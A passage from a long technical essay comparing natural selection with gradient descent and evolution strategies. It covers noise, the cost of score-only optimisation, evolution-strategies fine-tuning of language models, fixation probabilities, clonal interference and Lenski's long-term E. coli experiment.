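In plain SGD, the step is the slope times a learning rate that doesn't depend on the slope. Sourbut had shown only that steeper slopes give bigger steps, and nostalgebraist wanted to know when, if ever, the learning rate would be constant. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues had in effect already answered this in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020). They mutate one neural network at random and use a fixed rule to decide whether to keep each change. If the rule sometimes keeps slightly harmful changes, then for small mutations the average movement is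 a constant times the gradient. If it keeps only changes that do no harm, as the mutate-and-keep procedure did on the panel of switches, the average step has the same length however steep the slope is.

So a constant learning rate is possible but not guaranteed. Whitelam and colleagues also found the match in simulations with mutations of finite size, in shallow and deep networks.

The objection about noise is harder to answer. SGD's noise comes from using a small batch of data. If two parameters have slopes that average zero over the full dataset but rise and fall together from one example to the next, SGD will push them up and down together. In Sourbut's model, a mutation that raises both is no more likely than one that raises the first and lowers the second, and selection favours neither, so the two parameters wander independently.

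Sourbut replied that a contest between organisms is already a noisy sample of their true fitness, and that a model with varying environments could produce such correlations. This seems right. If dry years favour both long beaks and large bodies and wet years favour the opposite, the two traits will fluctuate together. But mutation would still add noise of its own. Sourbut conceded that the proof doesn't show that the two kinds of noise match, but considered the difference unimportant.

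Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, prove a result that includes the batch noise. Their algorithm tries N tiny random changes to a network, scores them all on the same batch, and keeps the best. If the loss is smooth and its gradient is not zero, the change it keeps converges to the step SGD would have taken on that batch as N goes to infinity and the changes shrink to zero.

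The theorem covers only algorithms that evaluate each change separately. This excludes genetic algorithms with crossover and evolution strategies, which average over many copies. Choosing the best of infinitely many candidates is also very unlike natural selection, where most beneficial mutations die out by chance.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, approaches the problem from biology and works out what noise an optimiser needs if it is to simulate an asexual population faithfully. Mutation adds a variance of μ² in every direction each generation. Some of this variance stays as differences within the group of organisms that the simulation follows, and the rest must appear as random movement of the group's average. To leading order, the covariance of that movement is

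W = μ²I − (V_next − V_now),

where I is the identity matrix and V is the covariance matrix of the group. SGD becomes a valid simulation of evolution once it includes this noise, while Adam also needs a change to its momentum term. Ordinary SGD has only its batch noise, so Grimmer's result supports nostalgebraist's complaint. Nobody has directly measured the corresponding noise in real populations, according to Vanchurin, so biologists can't yet say which learning algorithm evolution resembles most closely.

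nostalgebraist expected a population with many variants, spread over a neural network's loss landscape, to split into groups that each follow their own path, like tendrils of dye in water. Sourbut's version with recombination prevents this by assuming that the population keeps mixing. Sourbut agreed that the formation of new species is a real difference between evolution and gradient descent, but thought it had little relevance to AI training.

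A population with many variants can still follow a fitness gradient, even without recombination. In *Convergence of population processes with small and frequent mutations*, Champagnat and Hass (2023) prove that the dominant trait of a large asexual population with frequent mutations does so, provided that the effects of mutations are small but not too small for the size of the population.

All the proofs use a limit of small mutations. Outside that limit, natural selection differs from SGD because it depends on more than the local slope. SGD uses only the slope at the current point, however large its step. A mutation of finite size lands some distance away, so its success also depends on the landscape's curvature. Grimmer mentions an example from experiments with self-copying computer programs, known as the "survival of the flattest". At high mutation rates, programs that tolerate mutation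 can outcompete programs with a higher peak fitness.

Sourbut's central point was that the gradient follows from the mathematics, even though the model assumes only that fitter variants tend to win. nostalgebraist replied that this was inevitable because Sourbut's mutations treat all directions alike, so only the gradient could single one out. By that standard, almost every optimiser that uses scores or slopes is equivalent to gradient descent. Sourbut later accepted that "SGD" without qualification might mislead, and placed the models in the broader class of stochastic gradient methods.

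This broader description is better. In Sourbut's proof, evolution and SGD share an average direction as well as small steps and randomness, which is enough to answer a sceptic who accepts only the last two similarities. But the proof doesn't show that both find that direction with equally little work, and Yudkowsky's case for a large difference in speed depends on how much work each needs. It also doesn't extend claims about SGD's noise to evolution. For example, some researchers think batch noise helps SGD find solutions that work well on new data, but the proof doesn't show that evolution gets the same benefit.

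Arthur makes the converse claim, that SGD is a form of cumulative selection. One objection is that the variation in SGD isn't random, because the gradient biases it. Arthur responds that breeders also control variation in their animals, and breeding still meets Lewontin's conditions. The comparison seems strained, because a breeder raises many offspring and rejects some, whereas plain SGD produces one new set of parameters and always keeps it.

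### When fitness depends on the competition

Sourbut's proof requires a fixed fitness function. Similarly, Wright's and Lande's formulas describe a climb in mean fitness only if each variant's fitness doesn't depend on how common the others are, a condition that *Adaptive landscapes genetic distance and the evolution of quantitative characters* states explicitly. In nature, a variant's fitness often does depend on how common the others are.

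Biologists who work on *adaptive dynamics* drop this condition. They define the invasion fitness of a mutant as its growth rate while it is still rare and surrounded by the current residents. *The evolution of carrying capacity in constrained and expanding tumour cell populations* (2014) writes out their main result, the canonical equation, for cancer cells:

dx/dt = ½ μN(x) C · D(x).

Here x is the residents' traits, μ is the mutation rate, N(x) is the population size, C is a covariance matrix for the traits, and D(x) is the slope of invasion fitness for mutants very close to the residents. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) derives an equation of this kind from models that follow every individual, in the limit where mutations are rare and have small effects. For finite populations, *Evolution of discrete populations and the canonical diffusion of adaptive dynamics* adds a random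 term to the gradient term.

Selection can therefore follow a gradient even when competitors are evolving too, but the gradient changes as the population evolves, and following it does not necessarily raise mean fitness. In a forest, for example, suppose a tree slightly taller than its neighbours gets more light. Invasion fitness increases with height, so the trees evolve to be taller. Once they are all taller, none gets more light than before, but each has to grow and support a longer trunk. Mean fitness is lower than it was at the start, even though selection followed the gradient throughout.

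SGD on a fixed dataset has nothing like this, so Sourbut compares evolution to SGD only locally, and to self-play over longer periods.

Evolution and gradient descent can also differ in where they end up. Under the canonical equation, a population stops changing where the slope of invasion fitness is zero. Some of these points are stable peaks. At others, rare mutants on both sides do better than the residents, and the population splits into two branches, each of which may then follow its own gradient. A single network at a point with zero gradient cannot split this way.

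## What one evaluation tells each optimiser

Sourbut's proof shows that a mutating lineage moves, on average, in the same direction as gradient descent, but it doesn't establish how many trials the lineage needs before that direction can be distinguished from noise. Gradient descent finds the direction with one forward pass and one backward pass. An optimiser that uses only scores may need from a handful of trials to billions, depending on the number of parameters, d, and the shape of the loss.

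### Why the whole gradient is cheap

A network with two weights can show how backpropagation saves work. Suppose the input is 2. The first weight multiplies it by 3 to give 6, and the second multiplies the 6 by 0.5 to give an output of 3. The correct output is 1, so the squared error is (3 − 1)² = 4.

The backward pass starts at the output, where the slope of the error is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. The slope for the second weight is this slope times the value that entered the weight, or 4 × 6 = 24. To find the slope for the first weight, the program multiplies the output slope by the second weight, which gives 4 × 0.5 = 2, and then multiplies that by the original input, which gives 2 × 2 = 4.

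The program calculated the slope at the output once and used it for both weights. In a large network, millions of early weights affect the loss only through the values they pass to later layers. The program calculates how the loss depends on each of those values, then reuses the result for every earlier weight that affects that value. For each example, a typical layer does about one multiplication per weight in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one towards the slopes at the layer's inputs and one for the weight's own slope. Both passes together take about as much computation as three forward passes, whether the network has a thousand weights or a trillion.

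This takes memory, because the program has to keep intermediate values such as the 6 until the backward pass uses them. The program also needs a record of every operation in the network, and each operation must have a usable slope. Nothing in a finch stores the chain of events that led from its DNA to its number of chicks, so no backward pass is possible.

*Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (Yue, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a gradient query as returning d numbers and a score as returning one. This comparison can mislead, because a gradient with a billion slopes doesn't contain a billion facts about the world. If the batch is a single word, all of the slopes come from that word. The backward pass adds information about the network, by showing how much each weight contributed to the error.

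### What random perturbations reveal

Evolution strategies have to estimate the same slopes from scores. To see how well they can do, suppose the loss is a perfectly straight slope near the current settings, with a gradient g of length 1. The program draws N random directions v₁ to v_N, each a list of d independent normal random numbers with variance 1. It tests each direction forwards and backwards. Half the difference between the two scores, divided by the step size, is exactly g·vᵢ, the slope in that direction. The estimate of the gradient is

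ĝ = (1/N) Σ (g·vᵢ) vᵢ.

We can split each vᵢ into a part along g, of size uᵢ, and a part perpendicular to g. Along g, the estimate is the average of the uᵢ², which is about 1, so on average the estimate contains the whole gradient. In each of the other d − 1 directions, the estimate is an average of N products that are as likely to be positive as negative, and this average has variance 1/N. The squares of these d − 1 components add up to (d − 1)/N on average.

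Including the small error along g itself, the expected squared error is (d + 1)/N, as Kaya and Hashemi prove. The squared length of the estimate is therefore about 1 + (d + 1)/N, and only about 1 of that lies along the true gradient. The squared cosine of the angle between the two is about

N / (N + d + 1).

For a model with a billion parameters, this gives:

| Directions tested | Squared cosine | Angle to the true gradient |
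|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.00000003 | 89.99° |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 88.2° |
| 1 billion | 0.5 | 45° |

If the loss is a bowl that curves equally in every direction, the squared cosine is the share of a perfect gradient step's improvement that a step along the estimate can achieve, assuming both steps have the best possible length. With 30 directions per update, ES would need about 33 million updates to match one gradient step. With a million directions, it would need about 1,000. Both come to about a billion directions in total, as many as it would take to test the parameters one at a time. A larger population therefore reduces the number of serial steps here, but not the total number of evaluations.

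### Limits on every score-only method

*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2014) shows that on convex (bowl-shaped) problems, cleverer methods can't do much better than averaging random perturbations. With d parameters, the error of a good gradient method shrinks like 1/√k after k rounds, while that of a good method using pairs of scores shrinks like √(d/k), so the second needs about d times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy. No method using only a few scores per round can improve on the √(d/k) rate by more than a constant or, in some cases, a logarithmic factor.

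Neural network losses aren't convex, so theorists usually aim only to reach a point where the gradient is shorter than some small ε. In the worst case, this takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ noisy gradients. Xia and Yuan proved in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (October 2026) that reaching such a point using scores instead of gradients takes on the order of d/ε⁴ scores.

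Earlier work had left open the possibility that an algorithm could use the extra evaluations due to d just once, to learn which directions matter, and then reuse that knowledge for the rest of the search. Xia and Yuan ruled this out by constructing a loss with a long series of stages. Each stage has its own hidden direction, and scores from earlier stages give no useful information about it, so the algorithm has to search again. Even with noiseless scores, the number of evaluations required only falls to d/ε².

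These results assume that the algorithm can score different settings on the same random sample, so the luck of the sample largely cancels out. ES gets this benefit when every copy of a model receives the same batch, but no two finches live through exactly the same events. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Rates for Highly Smooth Strongly Convex Zeroth-Order Optimization*, studied the harder case in which every score has fresh noise. They found that the number of scores needed then grows with d², even for very smooth bowls. They point out that fewer scores are needed if each parameter contributes separately to the loss, which corresponds to genes without epistasis.

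All of these are worst-case results. They rule out a score-only method that beats the factor of d on every problem, but they don't show that training a particular model or evolving a particular organism is that hard.

### Fisher's geometric model

Biologists knew about the difficulty of random changes in many dimensions long before anyone trained a large network. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher pictured an organism as a point in a space with one axis for each of its n traits. The best possible combination of traits is another point, at distance z. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and it helps only if the organism ends up closer to the best point. The chance of this is approximately

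1 − Φ(r√n / 2z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below x.

Suppose a mutation moves an organism in a random direction by a tenth of its distance from the best point. The mutation helps about 44% of the time with 10 traits, 31% with 100 and 6% with 1,000. With 10,000 traits, only about three such mutations in ten million help. In a space with many dimensions, almost all of a random movement is at right angles to the direction of the best point, and a large movement at right angles takes the organism further away.

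Tiny mutations help nearly half the time, however many traits there are, as in Sourbut's proof. But they achieve little, and genetic drift usually removes them. With n independent traits, the most useful size of mutation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the part of it that points towards the best combination shrinks by another factor of √n. Each mutation can therefore cover only about 1/n of the remaining distance. The geneticist H. Allen Orr calculated in 2000 that the rate of adaptation in this model falls at least as fast as 1/n, which biologists call the cost of complexity. ES slows by much the same factor on an evenly curved bowl. But there may be far fewer independent traits than DNA bases.

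The usual reply is that most genes affect only a few traits. In 2010, Zhi Wang, Ben-Yang Liao and Jianzhi Zhang studied mutants of yeast, nematode worms and mice, and found that deleting a gene usually has an appreciable effect on only a tiny fraction of the traits measured. They also found that genes and traits fall into fairly separate groups, or modules. Genes that affected more traits tended to have a larger effect on each, which partly offsets the cost of complexity.

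Modules help only modestly when they improve one at a time. Suppose 990 of an organism's 1,000 traits are already ideal and ten are not. A mutation that changes all 1,000 helps 6% of the time, whereas a mutation of the same size that changes only those ten helps 44% of the time. But if the traits form 100 such modules and mutations are equally likely to hit each one, 99 out of 100 mutations miss the module that isn't ideal, so fewer than one in 200 helps. Each helpful mutation brings a larger gain, so if selection discards all the harmful ones, the average gain per mutation is about a third higher than without modules. The benefit is larger when many modules improve at once, which depends on whether a population can combine mutations from different lineages.

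### Language models trained from scores

Sarkar and colleagues got their results with EGGROLL, a method that makes huge populations practical. In ordinary ES, every copy needs its own random change to every weight, and a graphics chip spends most of its time moving those numbers. EGGROLL builds the change to each weight matrix by multiplying two thin random matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this can take as few as 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The copies also share the computation for the unchanged weights. Together, these two changes make training billion-parameter models with large populations about a hundred times faster. Kaya and Hashemi found that restricting the random changes in this way raises the estimate's squared error by only 0.098% at that width.

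Sarkar and colleagues trained a language model from scratch that they had designed without regard for gradients. All of its weights are 8-bit integers, and its only nonlinearity comes from clipping numbers that are too large for the format. Rounding to integers has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary backpropagation would provide little information about how to change the weights.

The population ranged from 2 to about a million, with the same amount of text per update. The smallest population did far worse than the larger ones. The network's depth and width suggest that it has about five million parameters. If so, one two-sided test gives a squared cosine of about two in ten million between the estimated and true gradients, and half a million tests give about 0.1.

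This comparison between populations is more informative than the one with backpropagation, which compared a recurrent network trained by ES with a transformer that used 32-bit numbers. The experiment shows that a score-only method can learn more from a fixed amount of text if it has much more computation.

ES does much better at *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model for a narrower task. EGGROLL beat GRPO on school maths problems as well as on the arithmetic puzzle, using a 7-billion-parameter model and the same eight chips for the maths problems. It could generate 8,192 answers at once, against 256 for GRPO. EGGROLL also trained a 14-billion-parameter model, for which GRPO ran out of memory. In 12 hours on 32 chips, it raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, from 13% to 30%.

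All these models were RWKV models, a recurrent type that needs little memory per answer and so leaves room for many copies. When Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned more conventional transformers, ES and GRPO did about equally well. Some of EGGROLL's advantage therefore comes from how well the method, the model and the chip suit one another.

Kaya and Hashemi's follow-up in September 2026 scores each direction only once. In 14 comparisons with EGGROLL at equal running time, it did statistically significantly better in 11 and significantly worse in none. On school maths problems, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 14.1 for one with 8 billion and 7.9 for one with 14 billion.

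Qiu and colleagues still have the most surprising results, because they changed every parameter and used only 30 copies per update. Earlier ES projects had used 10,000 or more copies for models a thousandth of the size. Their main test was Countdown, in which a model has to reach a target number from given numbers using basic arithmetic. For example, to reach 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, it could answer 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, with the best of three reinforcement-learning runs for each model.

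| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Qiu and colleagues used the same ES settings throughout but tuned the reinforcement-learning methods separately for each model, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour ES. But Countdown is a narrow task, and a model can improve a lot on it by learning the format and a few search habits.

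### Why 30 copies can be enough

For a 7-billion-parameter model and 30 copies, the squared cosine is about four in a billion. If the loss curved equally in every direction, a training run of a few hundred updates would barely reduce it.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, explain why the runs succeed anyway. For every unit that an update moves such a model in the useful direction, it moves it about 15,000 units in irrelevant ones. On a perfectly straight slope, those sideways movements would cost nothing. They do harm only where the loss curves, and the harm depends on how much it curves. In their model of the process, the expected improvement from one update is roughly

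αG − α²K / 2N.

Here α is the step size, G is the part of the slope detected from the scores, and K is the sum of the curvatures in all d directions. The number of parameters matters only through the curvatures. If they are all equal, K grows in proportion to d and the number of evaluations needed is again enormous, but if nearly all of them are close to zero, K can be small even in a model with billions of parameters.

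Once there are enough copies to make the second term small, adding more barely helps. Dailey and colleagues tested this by trying updates with different population sizes on snapshots of a 7-billion-parameter model, taken during training on small Sudoku puzzles. The improvement per update levelled off at around 30 copies, even though larger populations kept reducing the sideways movement.

They also found that, partway through training, all 30 copies often scored worse than the original model, yet the original kept improving. Random changes in a space this large have almost exactly the same length, so the curvature lowers every copy's score by nearly the same amount. ES subtracts the average score, which removes this shared penalty and leaves the differences due to the slope. It then takes a step only about an eleventh as long as the changes it tested. Natural selection can't scale a mutation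 down after testing it, because a finch's chick inherits either the whole mutation or none of it.

Smaller random changes produced some copies that beat the original, but they slowed training because small irregularities in the scores obscured the slope. In another test, Dailey and colleagues moved the model a short way towards the best of the 30 copies and ignored the rest. This method is closer to selection. It worked, but less well than using all the copies.

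Yue and colleagues give a more general account of when d overstates the difficulty. For simple bowl-shaped losses, they replace d times the largest curvature with the sum of all the curvatures, which they call the effective dimension. If the curvatures fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the sum is only about 21 for a billion parameters. If they fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, it stays below 1.7 however many parameters there are. This is consistent with the lower bounds, whose hard examples have many directions that matter.

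Fine-tuning seems to involve few important directions. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that adjusting a small number of combinations of parameters could work as well as adjusting all of them. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a more extreme case, in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through updates to just 13 parameters. The paper suggests that *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, leaves a model in a broad region of low loss, where only a few directions make much difference to any one task.

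Larger models may need fewer copies. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion parameters got worse late in training with 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, 16 copies did nearly as well as 64. If d determined how many copies a model needs, the larger models should have needed more.

*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) argues that even 30 is often unnecessary. Cho and Han used two directions per update and tested each one forwards and backwards. When answers are marked only right or wrong, the two tests of a direction can get the same score, and that direction then contributes nothing to the update. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model answering 16 questions at a time, this happened for about 19% of directions, so only about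 4% of updates had ties in both directions.

Training nevertheless collapsed, because the standard procedure rescales the scores by their spread. With only two directions, rescaling always gives one a score of +1 and the other −1, so a trivial difference causes as large an update as an important one. When Cho and Han switched the rescaling off, the same model improved to about 55% on school maths problems. A smaller model that started out poor at these problems stopped collapsing but didn't improve.

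One two-sided test per update can be enough to fine-tune a language model when the score is continuous, but it worked poorly when Sarkar and colleagues trained a model from scratch. Starting from a competent model therefore seems to matter a great deal.

This makes the large difference that Yudkowsky needs more plausible when evolution builds new organs than when it adjusts existing ones. A population of finches adapting to a drought already has working beaks and wings, and most changes to nonfunctional DNA don't affect fitness, so the effective dimension could be far below the three billion bases of a genome like ours. Building a new organ over millions of years may be more like training from scratch, although selection also has to keep the organism working throughout. Nobody has measured the effective dimension of either problem.

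### One reward at the end

Reinforcement learning on language models uses backpropagation, but it also has to learn from scores. In GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same question, and the program compares each answer's score with the group's average. It then makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

The backward pass computes exactly how each weight affects the probability of each token, but it doesn't identify which tokens made the answer right. A correct proof may contain a useless detour, and the detour receives the same credit as the decisive step. Backpropagation therefore solves the credit-assignment problem only inside the network, not along the length of the answer. This places reinforcement learning between supervised training, which has a target for every token, and ES, which has neither targets nor slopes.

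For this reason, long answers can reduce backpropagation's advantage. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Vemula and others, in which the number of samples needed to explore by changing parameters grows with the square of the number of parameters. For exploring by changing actions, it grows with the square of the number of options for each action and the fourth power of the episode's length. ES doesn't have to divide credit among thousands of tokens, because each copy of the model keeps the same changes for its whole answer.

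Measured in bits, supervised learning can also provide much more information than reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that one token of pretraining text can reveal at most about 16 bits, since a model may have to choose among some 100,000 possible tokens. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits. A right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit, and it may arrive only after thousands of tokens.

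Usually it gives less than one. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, learning the result of one attempt provides about 0.08 bits on average, because failure was almost certain. The essay *bits per sample* breaks the efficiency of learning into two factors:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample.

Reinforcement learning gets few samples per unit of compute because each sample is a long answer, and for most of training it also gets little information from each sample. Similarly, a finch makes thousands of decisions in its life, but the result is a single count of surviving chicks. The information gained from a whole generation of finches also depends on how their genes recombine.

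These counts are upper limits on information, and they don't measure how useful the information is. Much of the information in a token of web text doesn't help with mathematics, whereas a bit about whether a proof works is directly relevant. Even so, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the success of reinforcement learning as a puzzle.

A large part of the answer is probably that only a few directions matter in fine-tuning. *sft v rl* (2025) repeats an estimate by John Schulman, a researcher at Thinking Machines, for a standard set of maths problems. With 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, the rewards contain at most 320,000 bits. That is far too few to set billions of parameters independently, or even the three million in the smallest version of LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to a model. But 13 parameters stored at 16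 bits each hold only 208 bits.

The experiments in which ES beat GRPO are therefore weak evidence about how ES compares with gradient descent in general. Both methods learned from one score per answer, and both started with models that pretraining had already made competent. That pretraining used backpropagation, with a target for every token.

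## Population size and number of generations

When evolution strategies optimise an evenly curved, bowl-shaped function, doubling the population nearly halves the number of updates needed. In nature, a larger population saves proportionally fewer generations. It produces more mutations and loses fewer beneficial ones to chance, but each beneficial mutation still takes many generations to spread, whatever the population size.

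### What a larger population buys

In humans and some other mammals, about one in 100 million DNA bases mutates per generation, according to *The Population-Genetic Environment*. In a population of 10,000, any particular single-base change therefore occurs about once every 15,000 generations. Among eight billion people, it occurs about 50 times per generation.

Large populations can also find pairs of mutations that help only in combination. At a typical rate of 10⁻⁹ per base, two independent mutations would hit the right two bases of the same newborn about once in 10¹⁸ births. But mutations sometimes occur in clusters, so for two bases close together the rate is closer to one in 10¹¹ or 10¹². Mammal populations are still far too small for this to be likely, but bacterial populations can be large enough.

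The other benefit is less drift. Suppose a human gene variant at a frequency of 50% has an advantage of one in a million, and the effective population size is 20,000. Selection raises the variant's frequency by 0.000025 percentage points per generation, while drift moves it up or down by about 0.25 points, or 10,000 times as much. Because selection always acts in the same direction and drift doesn't, selection's cumulative effect would match drift's after about 100 million generations. But drift will eliminate either the variant or the alternative within tens of thousands of generations.

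The geneticist Motoo Kimura published a formula in 1957 for the chance that a mutation eventually spreads to everyone, which biologists call its fixation probability. For a new mutation in a species with two copies of each gene, it is approximately

P = 2s(Nₑ/N) / (1 − e^(−4Nₑs)),

where N is the head count and s is the advantage that one copy gives. With no advantage at all, P is 1/(2N), which is simply the mutation's starting frequency. Bacteria have one copy of each gene, so the 4 becomes a 2 and the chance without any advantage is 1/N.

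To use the formula we need Nₑ, which geneticists usually estimate from DNA that has no effect on fitness. Mutation adds differences to such DNA and drift removes them, so the fraction of bases at which two copies differ is about 4Nₑu, where u is the mutation rate. Two copies of the human genome differ at roughly one base in 1,000, so Nₑ is about 20,000. This is an average over about a million years, so the recent growth to eight billion people hardly affects it. Estimates are around one million for fruit flies and over 100 million for many bacteria.

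The last column of this table shows how likely a mutation with an advantage of one in a million is to spread to the whole population, compared with a mutation that has no effect.

| Species | Nₑ | Smallest advantage selection can reliably favour | Chance compared with no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 20,000 | 1 in 80,000 | 1.04 times |
| Fruit flies | 1 million | 1 in 4 million | 4.1 times |
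| Bacteria | 100 million | 1 in 200 million | 200 times |

So the fate of this mutation in humans depends almost entirely on luck, whereas in bacteria selection makes an enormous difference, although most copies still die out early.

The number of individuals (N) matters less than one might expect. If N rises tenfold and the effective population size (Nₑ) stays the same, ten times as many good mutations arise, but each is a tenth as likely to spread, so the same number spread on average. In very large populations, Nₑ only about doubles for each tenfold increase in N, mainly because a larger population does not separate a mutation from its neighbours on the chromosome.

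Species with a large Nₑ also tend to have lower mutation rates, down to about 10⁻¹¹ per base in some single-celled organisms. Most mutations are harmful, so selection favours more accurate DNA copying until the benefit of further improvement is too small to overcome drift. Species with large populations therefore get fewer new mutations per birth, which partly offsets their advantage in numbers.

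In *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution*, Paixão, Sudholt and colleagues (2015) put Kimura's formula into the mutate-and-keep procedure from the panel of switches. A mutant pattern replaces the current one with the probability the formula gives, so good changes often fail and bad ones occasionally succeed. This becomes a serious problem near the end, when 999 of 1,000 switches are right and all but one of the possible flips are harmful. The population then has to be large enough to reject nearly all the harmful ones.

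Paixão and colleagues proved that there is a sharp threshold at a population of about (ln n)/2β, where n is the number of switches and β is the advantage of one correct switch. Above it, the procedure solves the panel fairly quickly. Below it, the time needed grows exponentially with n. If each correct switch is worth 1%, their formula implies that a population of 100 will hover around 120 wrong switches, a population of 200 will hover around 18, and a population of 500 will usually have none. Drift here limits how good a design can get, as opposed to how fast it improves.

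Paixão and colleagues also found that drift can help the procedure cross a valley between two peaks. Accepting some harmful changes gives it a moderate advantage, though a wide valley still takes an extremely long time to cross.

### What it doesn't buy

Once a beneficial mutation has survived its first few risky generations, its carriers multiply exponentially. Desai and Fisher, in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, calculate that carriers with advantage s become a large fraction of a population of size N after about (1/s) ln(Ns) generations, and that spreading to the whole population takes roughly twice as long. With a 1% advantage, a mutation needs about 1,800 generations to take over a population of one million and about 3,200 to take over a population of one billion. It takes longer in the larger population because there are more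 organisms to replace. A common rule of thumb, (2/s) ln N, gives times roughly 30–50% longer in these examples.

In a small population this hardly matters, because each good mutation finishes spreading long before the next one gets going. The speed of evolution, measured as the increase in fitness per generation, is then

v = NU_b s²,

where U_b is the rate of beneficial mutations per individual. This speed is proportional to N, so doubling the population doubles it.

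In a large asexual population, new beneficial mutations arise while earlier ones are still spreading, so clonal interference wastes many of them. Meanwhile, a lineage that already has one good mutation may pick up a second and pull further ahead. Desai and Fisher estimate that the speed is then about

v ≈ 2s² ln(Ns) / ln²(s/U_b).

The logarithm arises because almost every individual in a large asexual population belongs to a lineage that will die out. A mutation with a 1% advantage has no lasting effect if it occurs in an average bacterium while others are already 4% fitter. Only mutations in the few fittest individuals matter in the long run, and extra individuals are mostly average. A larger population still helps indirectly, because selection takes longer to raise average fitness, which gives the fittest lineages time to accumulate more mutations.

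The next table shows how many generations pass, on average, for each beneficial mutation that the population gains. It assumes that each of these mutations gives a 1% advantage and that one occurs per 100,000 births.

| Population | If mutations never interfered | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| 10 million | 1 | about 210 |
| 1 billion | 0.01 | about 150 |

Increasing a population from ten million to a billion organisms makes evolution only 40% faster, and raising the mutation rate has a similarly weak effect. In the population of a billion, a beneficial mutation finishes spreading every 150 generations. Each one takes thousands of generations to spread, but several spread at once in the same lineage. The fittest members carry four or five more beneficial mutations than the average member.

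Desai and Fisher use "clonal interference" in a narrower sense, only for cases where a weak mutation loses to a stronger one. In their main model all beneficial mutations are equally strong, and some are lost because they arose in individuals with fewer other beneficial mutations. Both kinds of loss happen in real populations. The model also assumes that mutations don't affect one another's benefits and that beneficial mutations never run out, so it overestimates how long populations can keep adapting at the same speed.

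Recombination reduces the interference by combining good mutations. *Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations* (Neher, Shraiman and Fisher, 2010) found that even in large sexual populations, the speed of adaptation grows only with the logarithm of N, but it also rises with the square of the recombination rate.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The biologist Richard Lenski started the best-known test of these ideas on 24 February 1988, according to the timeline in Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*. He filled 12 flasks with a sugar solution and added nearly identical *E. coli* bacteria to each. Every day, apart from pauses for moves and the pandemic, someone has transferred 1% of each population to a fresh flask. The bacteria grow back a hundredfold by the next day, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations.

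A full flask holds 10 millilitres at about 50 million cells per millilitre, according to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*. The population therefore varies between 5 million and 500 million every day. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them, so researchers can make a population compete against its own ancestors.

The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *Return of the coli* (2025) reports that the experiment restarted in Michigan at 82,000 generations on 10 September 2025, after three years in Texas. By late November the laboratory had frozen samples from generation 82,500. If the transfers have continued every day, most of the flasks will have reached about 85,000 generations by December 2026. Contamination has set two flasks back. In 2024 one was 2,500 generations behind the others and another was 500 behind, according to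 Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations*. In the terms used for the panel, 85,000 generations in one flask amount to about six trillion evaluations in 85,000 serial steps.

The bacteria improved quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Lenski's group measures fitness as the growth rate of an evolved population relative to that of its ancestor when the two compete in the same flask. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 generations gives fitness after t generations as

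w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095.

This comes to a gain of 26% after 2,000 generations, 46% after 10,000 and 72% after 60,000. The curve rises by 1% in about 20 generations at the start, but by generation 60,000 the same gain takes about 6,300 generations.

The curve has no upper limit, but another curve that levels off at 70% also fitted the early data reasonably well. To tell them apart, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations. Fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, compared with predictions of 3.9% from the curve without a limit and 1.3% from the curve with one. The bacteria were therefore still adapting to the same sugar solution after 60,000 generations.

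A model that produces the unlimited curve combines clonal interference with a kind of epistasis in which a good mutation helps less if the bacterium is already very fit. This epistasis explains the slowdown. Desai and Fisher's model does not include it, and the speed of adaptation in that model stays constant.

The trend doesn't seem to depend on how one measures fitness. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the competitions using the advantage per daily growth cycle instead of per generation. They found the same long-term pattern, but the fittest population differed between the two measures.

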